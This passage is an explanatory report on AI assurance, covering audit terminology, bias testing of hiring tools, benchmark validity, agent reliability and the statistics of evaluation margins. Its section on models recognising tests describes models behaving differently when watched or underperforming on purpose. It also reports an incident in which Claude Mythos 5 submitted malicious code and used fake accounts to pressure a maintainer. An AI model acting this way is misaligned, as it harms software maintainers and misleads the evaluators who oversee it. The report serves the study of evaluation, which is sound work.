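# AI assurance: building its evidence base and standards while the technology changes

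## What AI assurance is and what it has to show

AI assurance is the work of measuring and checking how far an AI system, or the company that makes it, deserves trust on a stated point, and reporting the result to others. The word comes from accountancy, where an outside firm examines a company's books on behalf of investors who cannot examine them themselves. People in cyber security and quality management borrowed it, and UK policymakers adopted it for AI in 2021. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives a short official definition: assurance "measures, evaluates and communicates the trustworthiness of AI systems".

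In practice, people use the term "AI assurance" loosely. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told an accountants' conference that the term has no fixed definition yet, according to ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025). Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found people using "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably.

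An example helps to distinguish the terms. An employer with two thousand applications for a handful of jobs is considering a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. The supplier claims that the tool works equally well for men and women, older and younger people, and different ethnic groups. The employer cannot see how the tool works. Recruiters often lack the specialist knowledge to assess such products, according to *Helping recruiters to innovate responsibly with data driven tools* (2021), a post from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). CDEI was a UK government body that later became a unit of DSIT.

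An evaluation of this tool is a test in which someone feeds it CVs under set conditions and records the output. An audit is a structured check against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. The auditor may use test results, read documents and interview staff. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that the tool, or its supplier, meets the requirements. Accreditation assesses whether the certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial, and does not assess the tool itself. These meanings follow *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Their umbrella term is "conformity assessment", which means any demonstration of whether something meets stated requirements. The result can be negative, and a positive result is not by itself a legal guarantee.

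In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw the line between audit and assurance differently. They use "audit" for examining what a system produces, mostly after release and to find faults. Assurance, in their sense, also covers how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other authors call all of this auditing. ISO/IEC's definition of an audit is also broad enough to cover processes and management systems, so the narrower sense is a choice of emphasis.

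### Where the policy term came from

CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* put the term "AI assurance" into UK policy in December 2021. It started from a distinction between trust and trustworthiness. People may trust a system that doesn't deserve it or avoid one that does, and both mistakes do harm. Avoiding them means solving an information problem (finding out whether the system deserves trust) and a communication problem (getting the evidence to people who need it, in a form they can use). CDEI proposed a market of independent assessors, supported by standards, a profession and regulators. It also warned that companies might buy assurance selectively, on whatever points helped their reputation, a practice it called ethics washing.

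DSIT published its introductory guide in February 2024 and *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), for employers buying hiring tools, a month later. In November, DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reported 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, 84 of them specialists, but no fully active certification scheme. DSIT's research found that 98% of UK industry knew of risk assessments, but only 62% knew of bias audits. DSIT promised a further roadmap on third-party assurance, which it published in 2025. It also said it would update the introductory guide regularly, but the guide's web page lists no changes since the day of publication. Parallel Parliament's *Recruitment* (2025) records that a minister answering a question about AI in hiring in November 2025 still pointed to the March 2024 guidance.

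### From a claim to a decision

Assurance of the supplier's ranking tool has five parts: the supplier's claim about the tool, evidence for that claim, a criterion that sets how good is good enough, an assessor's judgement, and the employer's decision, based on that judgement, whether to sign a contract. This scheme is close to one that CDEI took from accountancy. If any part fails, the employer has nothing to rely on, even if the others are sound.

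An assessor can't measure the claim "Our tool is fair." "Ranks applicants equally well across groups" is better, but it doesn't specify the groups, the jobs or the version of the tool, and "equally well" has at least two meanings. It could mean that men and women reach the shortlist at the same rate, or that the tool identifies strong candidates as reliably among women as among men. A tool that chose men on merit and women at random could meet the first standard and fail badly on the second.

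A claim can also be precise and true but irrelevant. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models write applications and nine models assess them, for ten jobs with fifty candidates each. The assessing models consistently preferred applications written by certain models, whatever the candidate's qualifications, and favoured their own output. This puts applicants who used a less favoured model at a disadvantage that a comparison of men with women may not reveal.

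Evidence has to fit the claim it supports, and the cleanest design changes one factor while holding the others constant. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built pairs of candidate profiles with the same education and work history, differing only in a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. They asked fourteen language models whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen, and each model judged 24,024 pairs. The results are strong evidence about yes-or-no screening by those models under the researchers' instructions, but weaker evidence about a ranking tool in which a supplier has added its own instructions and filters to a model. An experiment by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses, comes closer to testing claims about ranking tools. In it, three language models scored sets of 80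 equally qualified candidates of different races and genders, in 39,814 pairings with job descriptions.

Even the right test can use the wrong data. DSIT's recruitment guidance includes an illustrative case in which a ranking tool performed 20% worse in the employer's pilot than in the procurement tests. The supplier suspected that the employer's data labelling was the cause, and changing the labels helped.

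The assessor then needs a criterion. Under the four-fifths rule, which US regulators set in 1978, a hiring procedure is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites the rule as a yardstick for AI hiring tools. The verdict can depend on whether the assessor looks at the ratio between two rates or the gap between them. In the field experiment that made the paired-résumé method famous, employers in Boston and Chicago called back about 6.5% of invented applicants with Black-sounding names and about 9.7% of those with White-sounding names. The gap is 3.2 percentage points and the ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. The same gap between rates of 50% and 53.2% gives a ratio of 0.94, which passes. An assessor who chooses between the gap and the ratio after seeing the results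 can more or less choose the verdict, which is why Bogen wants evaluators to define the acceptable range before they test. DSIT says that without agreed standards "we have advice, not assurance". The four-fifths rule also covers only selection rates, so it doesn't help with the second meaning of "equally well".

The assessor must then judge whether the evidence meets the criterion for the claim, and say how certain that judgement is. A result of "passed" alone does not show whether the assessor spent an afternoon with the supplier's slides or a month with its data. Accountants have long used the term "limited" assurance for a lighter examination and "reasonable" assurance for a deeper one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes similar grades for audits of leading AI companies, so that readers know which assumptions nobody has tested.

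The last link is the employer. In another of DSIT's illustrative cases, a bias audit finds that a CV-scoring tool may put disabled and neurodivergent applicants at a disadvantage. The buyer still uses the tool, but sends anyone who declares a disability to a human reviewer instead and tells applicants about that route. The audit was worth paying for because its finding reached someone who could act on it, though the remedy depends on applicants being willing to declare. An employer who reads no further than the word "audited" doesn't get this benefit, and neither does one who uses a tool tested on graduate jobs to fill warehouse shifts. Such mistakes can lead to lawsuits. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

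### Who assesses, and what they assess

If the supplier tests its own tool, that is first-party assessment. If the employer tests it before buying, that is second-party assessment, because the employer has an interest as a user. A third party, in ISO/IEC's sense, is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An outside consultant who acts for the supplier and under its control still counts as first party. Kim and colleagues define third parties more loosely, as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that could include someone from another department of the same company.

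CDEI thought first- and second-party work would often fall short because business interests give outsiders reason to doubt it. The Department for Business and Trade's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK* (2023) disclaims any general preference for third parties. Using a third party involves a trade-off, since the supplier's own engineers can see training data and past failures that an outside auditor may never see. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree, and her questions are good ones for the employer to ask about any audit report: who decided which systems the auditor could examine, who set the questions, and who controlled what was released?

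What is assessed matters as much as who assesses it. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it. In DSIT's example, GPT-4 is the model and ChatGPT is the system. The organisation that supplies the system has its own procedures for testing, complaints and updates. The employer in our example might see evidence about any of the three, but evidence about one does not carry over to the others. For instance, the British Standards Institution (BSI) certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, as its representative told the ICAEW conference. The employer can learn from such a certificate that the supplier runs an orderly process, but not whether the tool ranks women and men equally well. Similarly, a good test result does not show that the supplier will test again after the next release. Kim and colleagues therefore want assessors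 to look at process and outcome together, though they admit that their framework does not establish that better process causes better outcomes.

### How a kettle earns its mark

People who buy an electric kettle don't have to test it themselves, because a set of institutions has done it for them. The UK government's *The UK's National Quality Infrastructure* describes these institutions. A standards body, BSI in the UK, publishes agreed requirements. Laboratories and certifiers check products against them, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks the laboratories and certifiers. The National Physical Laboratory maintains the reference measurements, so that a degree or a volt is the same in every test room. Market surveillance authorities look for unsafe goods already on sale.

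The requirements are concrete. The kettle standard from the IEC (2024), the international body for electrical standards, covers appliances of up to ten litres and 250 volts. It limits surface temperature, includes a spillage test with salt solution and specifies how strong the handle must be. BSI's *Electrical Appliance Testing and Certification Guide* (2025) explains that a manufacturer who wants the Kitemark, BSI's voluntary quality mark, sends in samples for testing and opens the factory to inspectors. The CE and UKCA marks are the compulsory ones for sale in the EU and Great Britain. BSI both publishes standards and sells certification, which is one reason it matters that a different body does the accrediting.

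The same institutions have started working on AI. UKAS has accredited BSI to certify in the field, and the National Physical Laboratory is to lead a Centre for AI Measurement, the British Measurement & Testing Association reports. So the employer may soon see a familiar mark on a ranking tool. It is harder to say what evidence could support that mark in place of the salt water and handle tests.

### What is different about AI

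A kettle can be tested on how it boils water, but a general-purpose language model can screen CVs, draft rejection letters and do much else, so no list of tests covers everything a buyer might do with it. Szpruch told the ICAEW conference that nobody can evaluate a system without knowing exactly how it will be used. He called the performance tests that OpenAI publishes for its models useful first steps, but very generic.

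A language model may also answer the same question differently when asked again, because it normally picks its words with some randomness. Gao and colleagues set that randomness to zero to make each decision repeatable. A supplier may well not do this, in which case a single test run is only a sample of what the tool does.

The largest difference is the pace of change. The previous edition of the kettle standard was published in 2012 and served for twelve years with two amendments. Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap in invitations changed across OpenAI models released over three years. GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, invited White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than otherwise identical Black-named ones. GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024, invited Black-named candidates more often, by 0.61 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable gap. The researchers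 suspect that changes in the later stages of training caused these shifts, but they did not test this. If a supplier had moved its ranking tool from each model to the next, each switch would have put the previous audit out of date. After the first switch, the existing audit would have warned of bias against Black-named candidates when the tool was now biased against White-named ones.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the assessment. ISO/IEC calls this surveillance, and kettle factories already undergo it. But *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* points out that a paired-résumé audit needs dozens of matched CVs for each type of job, and that repeating it whenever a supplier retrains its model is too slow for the pace at which software teams release. In DSIT's illustrative case of a tool that reviews job descriptions, the employer asks for a bias audit every six months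 and after major updates. One such update turns out to reduce the number of women applying, and the supplier withdraws it. Without the requirement to audit after major updates, the employer could have relied on an audit of the old version for up to six months while the new one put women off applying.

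## Whether a test measures what it claims to measure

Repeating an audit after every update helps only if the test behind it measures the right thing. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI, because nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. They judge a test by its construct validity, which is how well it measures what its makers say it measures.

Much of the evidence about language models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose a company offers a hospital a chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. The company claims the chatbot is safe for patients, and as evidence it reports that the underlying model correctly answered 92% of a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The argument from the score to the claim has five steps, any of which can fail.

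The company first has to name the quality that matters. The exam questions were written to test medical knowledge, but the company is claiming that its chatbot is safe. A chatbot can know medicine very well and still tell someone who is having a heart attack not to worry.

The next step is to define "safe for patients". It could mean that the chatbot never suggests a dangerous dose, that it sends people with an emergency to hospital, or that its users fare no worse than people who phone a nurse. Each meaning needs a different test. If the company wants to claim all three, it should measure them separately, because a good average can hide poor results on emergencies.

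The tasks then have to sample the situations that the definition covers. A medical exam question gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results, and one of the listed answers is right. A real patient might write only that her stomach hurts again and forget to mention that she takes blood thinners. The best reply may be another question, which a multiple-choice test cannot credit. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from mathematics. The AIME, an American mathematics exam, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

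Scoring a medical test by counting right answers gives a slip about vitamins the same weight as a missed heart attack. If a hospital prefers free-text answers, someone has to grade them. Evaluators often use another language model for this, and then they need to check its grades against doctors' grades.

Finally, the company has to justify drawing conclusions about real use from the score. The best evidence would be that models with higher scores go on to give patients safer advice. An easier check is whether the test's scores rise and fall with those of other tests of the same trait (convergent validity) and do not simply follow those of tests of something else (discriminant validity). If exam scores closely follow general-knowledge scores but hardly follow doctors' ratings of the chatbot's advice, the exam is a poor guide to safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both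 checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark developers handle these steps. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen those for relevance, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers then kept 445. For each article, a reviewer recorded how the authors defined the quality they were measuring, where their tasks came from, how they scored the answers and how they supported their claims.

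Nearly all of the articles had a weakness somewhere. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested notions such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, all the items came from whatever datasets were at hand, and in another 27.0%, some did. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest cannot tell a real difference between two models from chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

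These figures describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper includes no argument for its validity. The coding also involved a good deal of judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out tests that AI companies release without peer review, and it stops at 2024. These limitations do little to weaken the finding that 84% of benchmarks lacked statistics, since that is one of the easier things for a reviewer to check.

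Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers do eight things: define the quality they want to measure, avoid measuring other things along with it, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test items to leak, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the claim they draw from the score. They did not test whether benchmarks that follow this advice are better at predicting real-world performance, so the advice is supported only by measurement theory and the faults they found.

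Bean and colleagues try the list out on GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems, and judge it generally valid as a measure of school maths. Its creators wrote new questions, said what they were testing and noticed that arithmetic slips could obscure a model's reasoning. But solving the problems also takes reading comprehension, which the test doesn't measure separately, and the creators did no error analysis. Bean and colleagues are more doubtful about reading a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. The company with the medical chatbot also treats a test score as a measure of something broader.

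### Leaked questions

Even a well-designed benchmark can lose its validity after publication. Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are published. A model trained on a benchmark question may reproduce the answer from memory. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen even when developers act in good faith. Models do significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. A popular benchmark can also lose validity without contamination, because developers keep the techniques that happen to raise its scores.

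The usual remedy is to keep some questions secret. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme will start with large models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

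When a test's questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for errors. Researchers who checked τ-bench, a public test in which a model acts as a customer service agent, found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). A buyer looking at a score from a secret test has to trust that someone has checked its questions in the same way. An alternative to secrecy is to have software generate new questions for each run, though this suits arithmetic better than medicine.

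### The software around the model

A benchmark score measures a model together with the tools and other setup the tester gave it. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", which introduced the GSM8K benchmark, gave its model a calculator, and a tester who leaves the calculator out will get a different result from the same questions.

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has the most detailed list of such influences. The network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. The wording of the prompt can affect the result, as can the amount of reasoning the tester allows the model before it answers. Safeguards can make a model refuse questions it could answer. Companies that run the same model for customers may offer materially different versions of it, for example by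 storing its numbers less precisely to save computing power or by limiting how much text it can take in. Even when a model's randomness is set to zero, its output can vary with how the provider batches requests.

An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do at its best has to adjust prompts and settings until it performs well. But if they try thirty prompts on the same questions and report the best score, that score partly reflects how many prompts they tried. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to divide the questions into separate sets. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30%, which nobody should look at beforehand, for the final score.

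The company may have scored 92% using long reasoning and a carefully tuned prompt, and then sold the hospital a cheaper configuration. The hospital should ask which model version, provider and settings produced the score, and whether the system it uses with patients will have the same ones.

### Averages that hide unreliable behaviour

Two systems can have the same average score but be very different to work with. Suppose two AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps) are tested repeatedly on the same ten tasks. One always succeeds on the same seven and fails on the other three, while the other has a 70% chance of succeeding on each task. Both average 70%, but only the first agent's owner can tell in advance which kinds of task to give to a person instead.

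Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University built measures that separate these cases. To score the consistency of outcomes, they take the share of runs, *p*, in which an agent succeeds at a task, calculate (2*p* − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. In the example, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.16. If the second agent's runs are independent, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time but in all five only 17% of the time, and a developer can truthfully advertise the larger number.

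Consistency is one of four qualities they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Robustness means performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability means an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety, in their narrow sense, means failures do limited damage. They split the four qualities into twelve measures and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had no known errors. The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

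Over those two years, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Stated confidence moved closer to actual success rates, particularly in Anthropic's Claude models. On GAIA, however, agents got no better at telling which tasks they had solved and which they had failed. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

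The faulty answer keys in τ-bench also affected the predictability scores. Almost every agent scored better on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set. An agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

An agent that succeeds every time is consistent by definition, but most uses begin well before models are that good, so reliability still has to be measured separately from success rate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may or may not fail in ways its owner can anticipate. How much this matters depends on whether anyone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such an agent may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its output, but think it could be unacceptable working without that review.

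The trend is less secure than the method because it rests on two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up, and on a language model's judgments of safety violations. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The measures can remain useful for new models even if the results date quickly.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a kettle heats water the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen. The model might behave well because it is being observed, do badly on purpose to seem less capable, or misbehave because it assumes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

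Newer models are better at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body within DSIT. They showed twelve models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and in every family of commercial models the newest did best.

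This measures how well models can tell a test from real use when asked. It does not establish that they raise the question unprompted or act on the answer. The mix of records in the collection can also change which model appears most aware, because records of Claude models at work looked more like real use to every judge, whatever the content of the task.

Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but a model may recognise one without writing anything about it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment, a judgement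 of whether a model behaves as intended, because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard such results are to interpret. During a cyber security test by UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports that no harm resulted. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute later replayed the scenario in simulation, newer Claude models attacked less often and noted more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have trained the newer models better, or they may have behaved better because they recognised the test. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts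 to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A model's belief that it is in a test can also be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, that Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that nothing is real.

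If a model recognises a test and behaves well in it, the evaluator learns little about how it behaves elsewhere. The International Network asks evaluators to report any remarks the model makes about being tested alongside the results, and warns that the absence of such remarks doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the test. More realistic tests would help, as would [evidence from real use]. For the medical chatbot, this is probably a smaller worry than the choice of questions, since exam questions are easy to recognise anyway.

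### NIST's draft guidance

NIST has tried to turn much of this into a routine. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. NIST's notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as voluntary guidance for technical staff who test language models and agents with automatically scored benchmarks. The draft has three stages.

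The evaluator first decides what the test is for and chooses benchmarks that suit that purpose. The hospital could have stopped the company at this step, because exam questions aren't a suitable way to find out whether patients will be safe.

The middle stage covers designing the test, running it, tracking results and looking for bugs. The design should allow fair comparison between models, resemble real use, control costs and, where the purpose requires it, bring out a model's best performance. These aims conflict, since identical prompts, for example, make for a clean comparison but may suit one model better than another.

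The last stage is analysis and reporting. Evaluators should state how uncertain their results are (covered further in NIST's companion document, AI 800-3), share details of the test and claim only what the test supports. A company that followed this advice would report that its model answered 92% of a named set of exam questions under stated settings, without calling the model safe.

NIST does not plan to publish the comments it received, so the known criticisms are those that commenters released themselves. The most detailed is Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues. The researchers praise the draft's structure but object that it focuses on what models can do and gives too little attention to how reliably they do it. The draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off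 between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, along with reworded prompts, deliberately introduced faults and a check on the agent's confidence. They also want reports to describe the worst failures as well as the average, and ask NIST to warn readers that higher accuracy doesn't imply higher reliability.

They are recommending their own framework, and it is expensive. Five ordinary runs and five reworded ones mean running every task ten times instead of once, before adding tests with deliberately broken tools. This would be hardest on small independent evaluators, and the International Network still considers it an open question what they should drop first. The expense seems easy to defend for an agent that issues refunds without supervision, but it may not be worth it for a first comparison of a dozen models.

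The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to treat behavioural safety as a separate subject for evaluation, to address tests done for certification, and to acknowledge that many readers of the results, such as insurers, have no technical training. The hospital's managers also lack that training, but the draft is written for a technical audience.

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026, but the International Network's guide, published in July, already builds on it and links to the January draft. NIST has since moved on to another type of test, the uplift study. On November 24 it released a draft for comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform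 a task with an AI system than with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. A similar study comparing patients who use the chatbot with patients who ring a nurse would give the hospital far more evidence about safety than the exam score does.

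## How much a test result can prove

Suppose the hospital replaces the exam questions with a better test. It collects 198 messages from real patients, and its doctors agree what an acceptable reply to each must contain. A chatbot replies acceptably to 80% of them. Some of that score is luck, and the hospital needs to know how much. Bean and colleagues found in their review that benchmark papers seldom help with this. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing test scores, points out that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

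Luck can affect a test result in two ways. The chatbot's answers are partly random, so it may handle a message well today and badly tomorrow. The hospital may also have happened to collect an easy batch of messages. Rerunning the test on the same messages shows how much the chatbot's randomness matters, but not whether the batch was easy.

The International Network's guide for outside evaluators does not cover how to interpret results. NIST addressed part of that gap in February 2026 with AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the companion to its draft on benchmark testing. The paper points out that a single percentage can mean either benchmark accuracy, which is a system's expected score on the fixed set of questions in the test, or generalised accuracy, which is its expected score on the wider population of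 questions that the test represents.

Sometimes only the fixed set of questions matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published. The hospital, however, wants to know how the chatbot will answer messages that patients haven't written yet.

### Two accuracies and two margins

The chatbot's chance of replying acceptably depends on the message. It may be close to 100% for a question about a sore throat and 40% for a muddled account of three medicines. The between-question variance, *B*, measures how much this chance varies between messages. The within-question variance, *W*, measures how much the result varies when the chatbot answers the same message repeatedly, averaged over all messages. A message that the chatbot always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to *W*.

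With *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

- for benchmark accuracy, *W*/(*nK*)
- for generalised accuracy, (*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*

Wang derives the benchmark formula for a single run, and averaging over *K* independent runs divides the result by *K*. The generalised formula follows from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). *B* affects generalised accuracy but not benchmark accuracy, where the questions never change. Extra runs don't reduce *B* because repeating a question gives no information about other questions.

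The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated this way would contain the true figure. Repeating the exercise means rerunning the same messages for benchmark accuracy and collecting new ones for generalised accuracy.

Suppose that *B* is 0.11 and *W* is 0.05 (both numbers are invented). With one run, the variance for generalised accuracy is (0.11 + 0.05)/198, or about 0.00081. Its square root is 0.028, which gives a margin of 5.6 percentage points. The same arithmetic for more runs gives these margins:

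| Runs per message | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±5.6 points |
| 10 | ±1.0 points | ±4.7 points |
| 100 | ±0.3 points | ±4.6 points |

After ten runs, the hospital knows to within a point how well the chatbot does on these 198 messages, but it still can't say whether the chatbot would score 76% or 84% on next year's. Running 1,980 different messages once each would produce the same number of replies as the ten runs and bring the generalised margin down to 1.8 points. However, new messages take doctors' time, while reruns mostly use computing.

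Evaluators can overstate or understate the uncertainty in a result. A common formula divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. On a single run of the hospital's test, it gives 5.6 points, which is right for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Evaluators understate the uncertainty when they rerun the same questions several times and report the small variation in the total as the margin of error for the model's ability. Wang finds this mistake in the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, a test with fewer than 100 tasks for agents that work at a command line.

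When each answer is simply right or wrong, a single run can't separate *B* from *W*. It gives only their sum, which for a score of 80% is always 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. An evaluator who wants the margin for benchmark accuracy therefore has to run at least some questions more than once. The spread of repeated answers to each question gives a more precise estimate of the run-to-run variance than the total scores do. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

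Miller advises against turning the model's randomness down to zero to get rid of *W*, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. His example is a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Without randomness, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so *W* disappears, but *B* triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The margin from a single run is no smaller than before, and averaging over more runs can no longer shrink it. In other cases, removing the randomness also shifts the score.

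### When a 3-point gap means something

Suppose a second chatbot scores 83% on the same 198 messages, the hospital ran both chatbots ten times, and *B* and *W* are the same for each. The margin on the gap between the scores is wider than the margin on either score, because the variance of the gap between two independent scores is the sum of their variances. For benchmark accuracy, the margin on the gap is 1.4 points, so the second chatbot is better on these messages. For generalised accuracy, it is 6.7 points, so the order could easily have been reversed with a different batch of messages. NIST's announcement of AI 800-3 says that some pairs of the models it tested may differ in this way, with a significant gap in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

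Because both chatbots answered the same messages, the hospital can get a more precise comparison by subtracting one chatbot's result from the other's on each message than by comparing two separate averages. If the batch was easy, it was probably easy for both, and the subtraction cancels much of that luck. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. If *B* and *W* are the same for both chatbots, the variance of the gap becomes (2*B*(1 − *r*) + 2*W*/*K*)/*n*, where *r* is the correlation between the two chatbots' chances of success across the messages. If *r* is 0.5, the margin falls from 6.7 points to 4.8. At 0.8 it is 3.2, slightly too wide to establish a 3-point gap, and at 0.9 it is 2.5, which is narrow enough.

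High correlations between models' results seem to be common. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models across many tests and found that models with similar overall scores tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models that each solve about half can detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Pairing the results by question or averaging over many runs lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests that score answers for correctness, so the pattern may not hold for tests of qualities such as tone or honesty.

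Miller uses invented figures to show how much testing whether differences could be due to chance can change a buyer's reading of a results table. One model beats another by about 3 points on both HumanEval and a multilingual maths test, but loses by 2.5 points on a third test, MATH. When the models are compared question by question, only the MATH result, from 5,000 questions, is distinguishable from chance, and it favours the second model.

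An evaluator can use the same formulas before a test to judge whether it is worth running. Miller calculates the smallest gap that a paired test of 198 questions would detect four times out of five, assuming more run-to-run variation than in the hospital's case. The gap is 13.2 points with one run of each question and 7.5 points with ten. In another of his examples, which assumes no run-to-run variation, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions.

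An outsider needs both models' results on every question to make a paired comparison, and a published average doesn't include them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing this data should be a standard part of evaluation.

### Questions that come in groups

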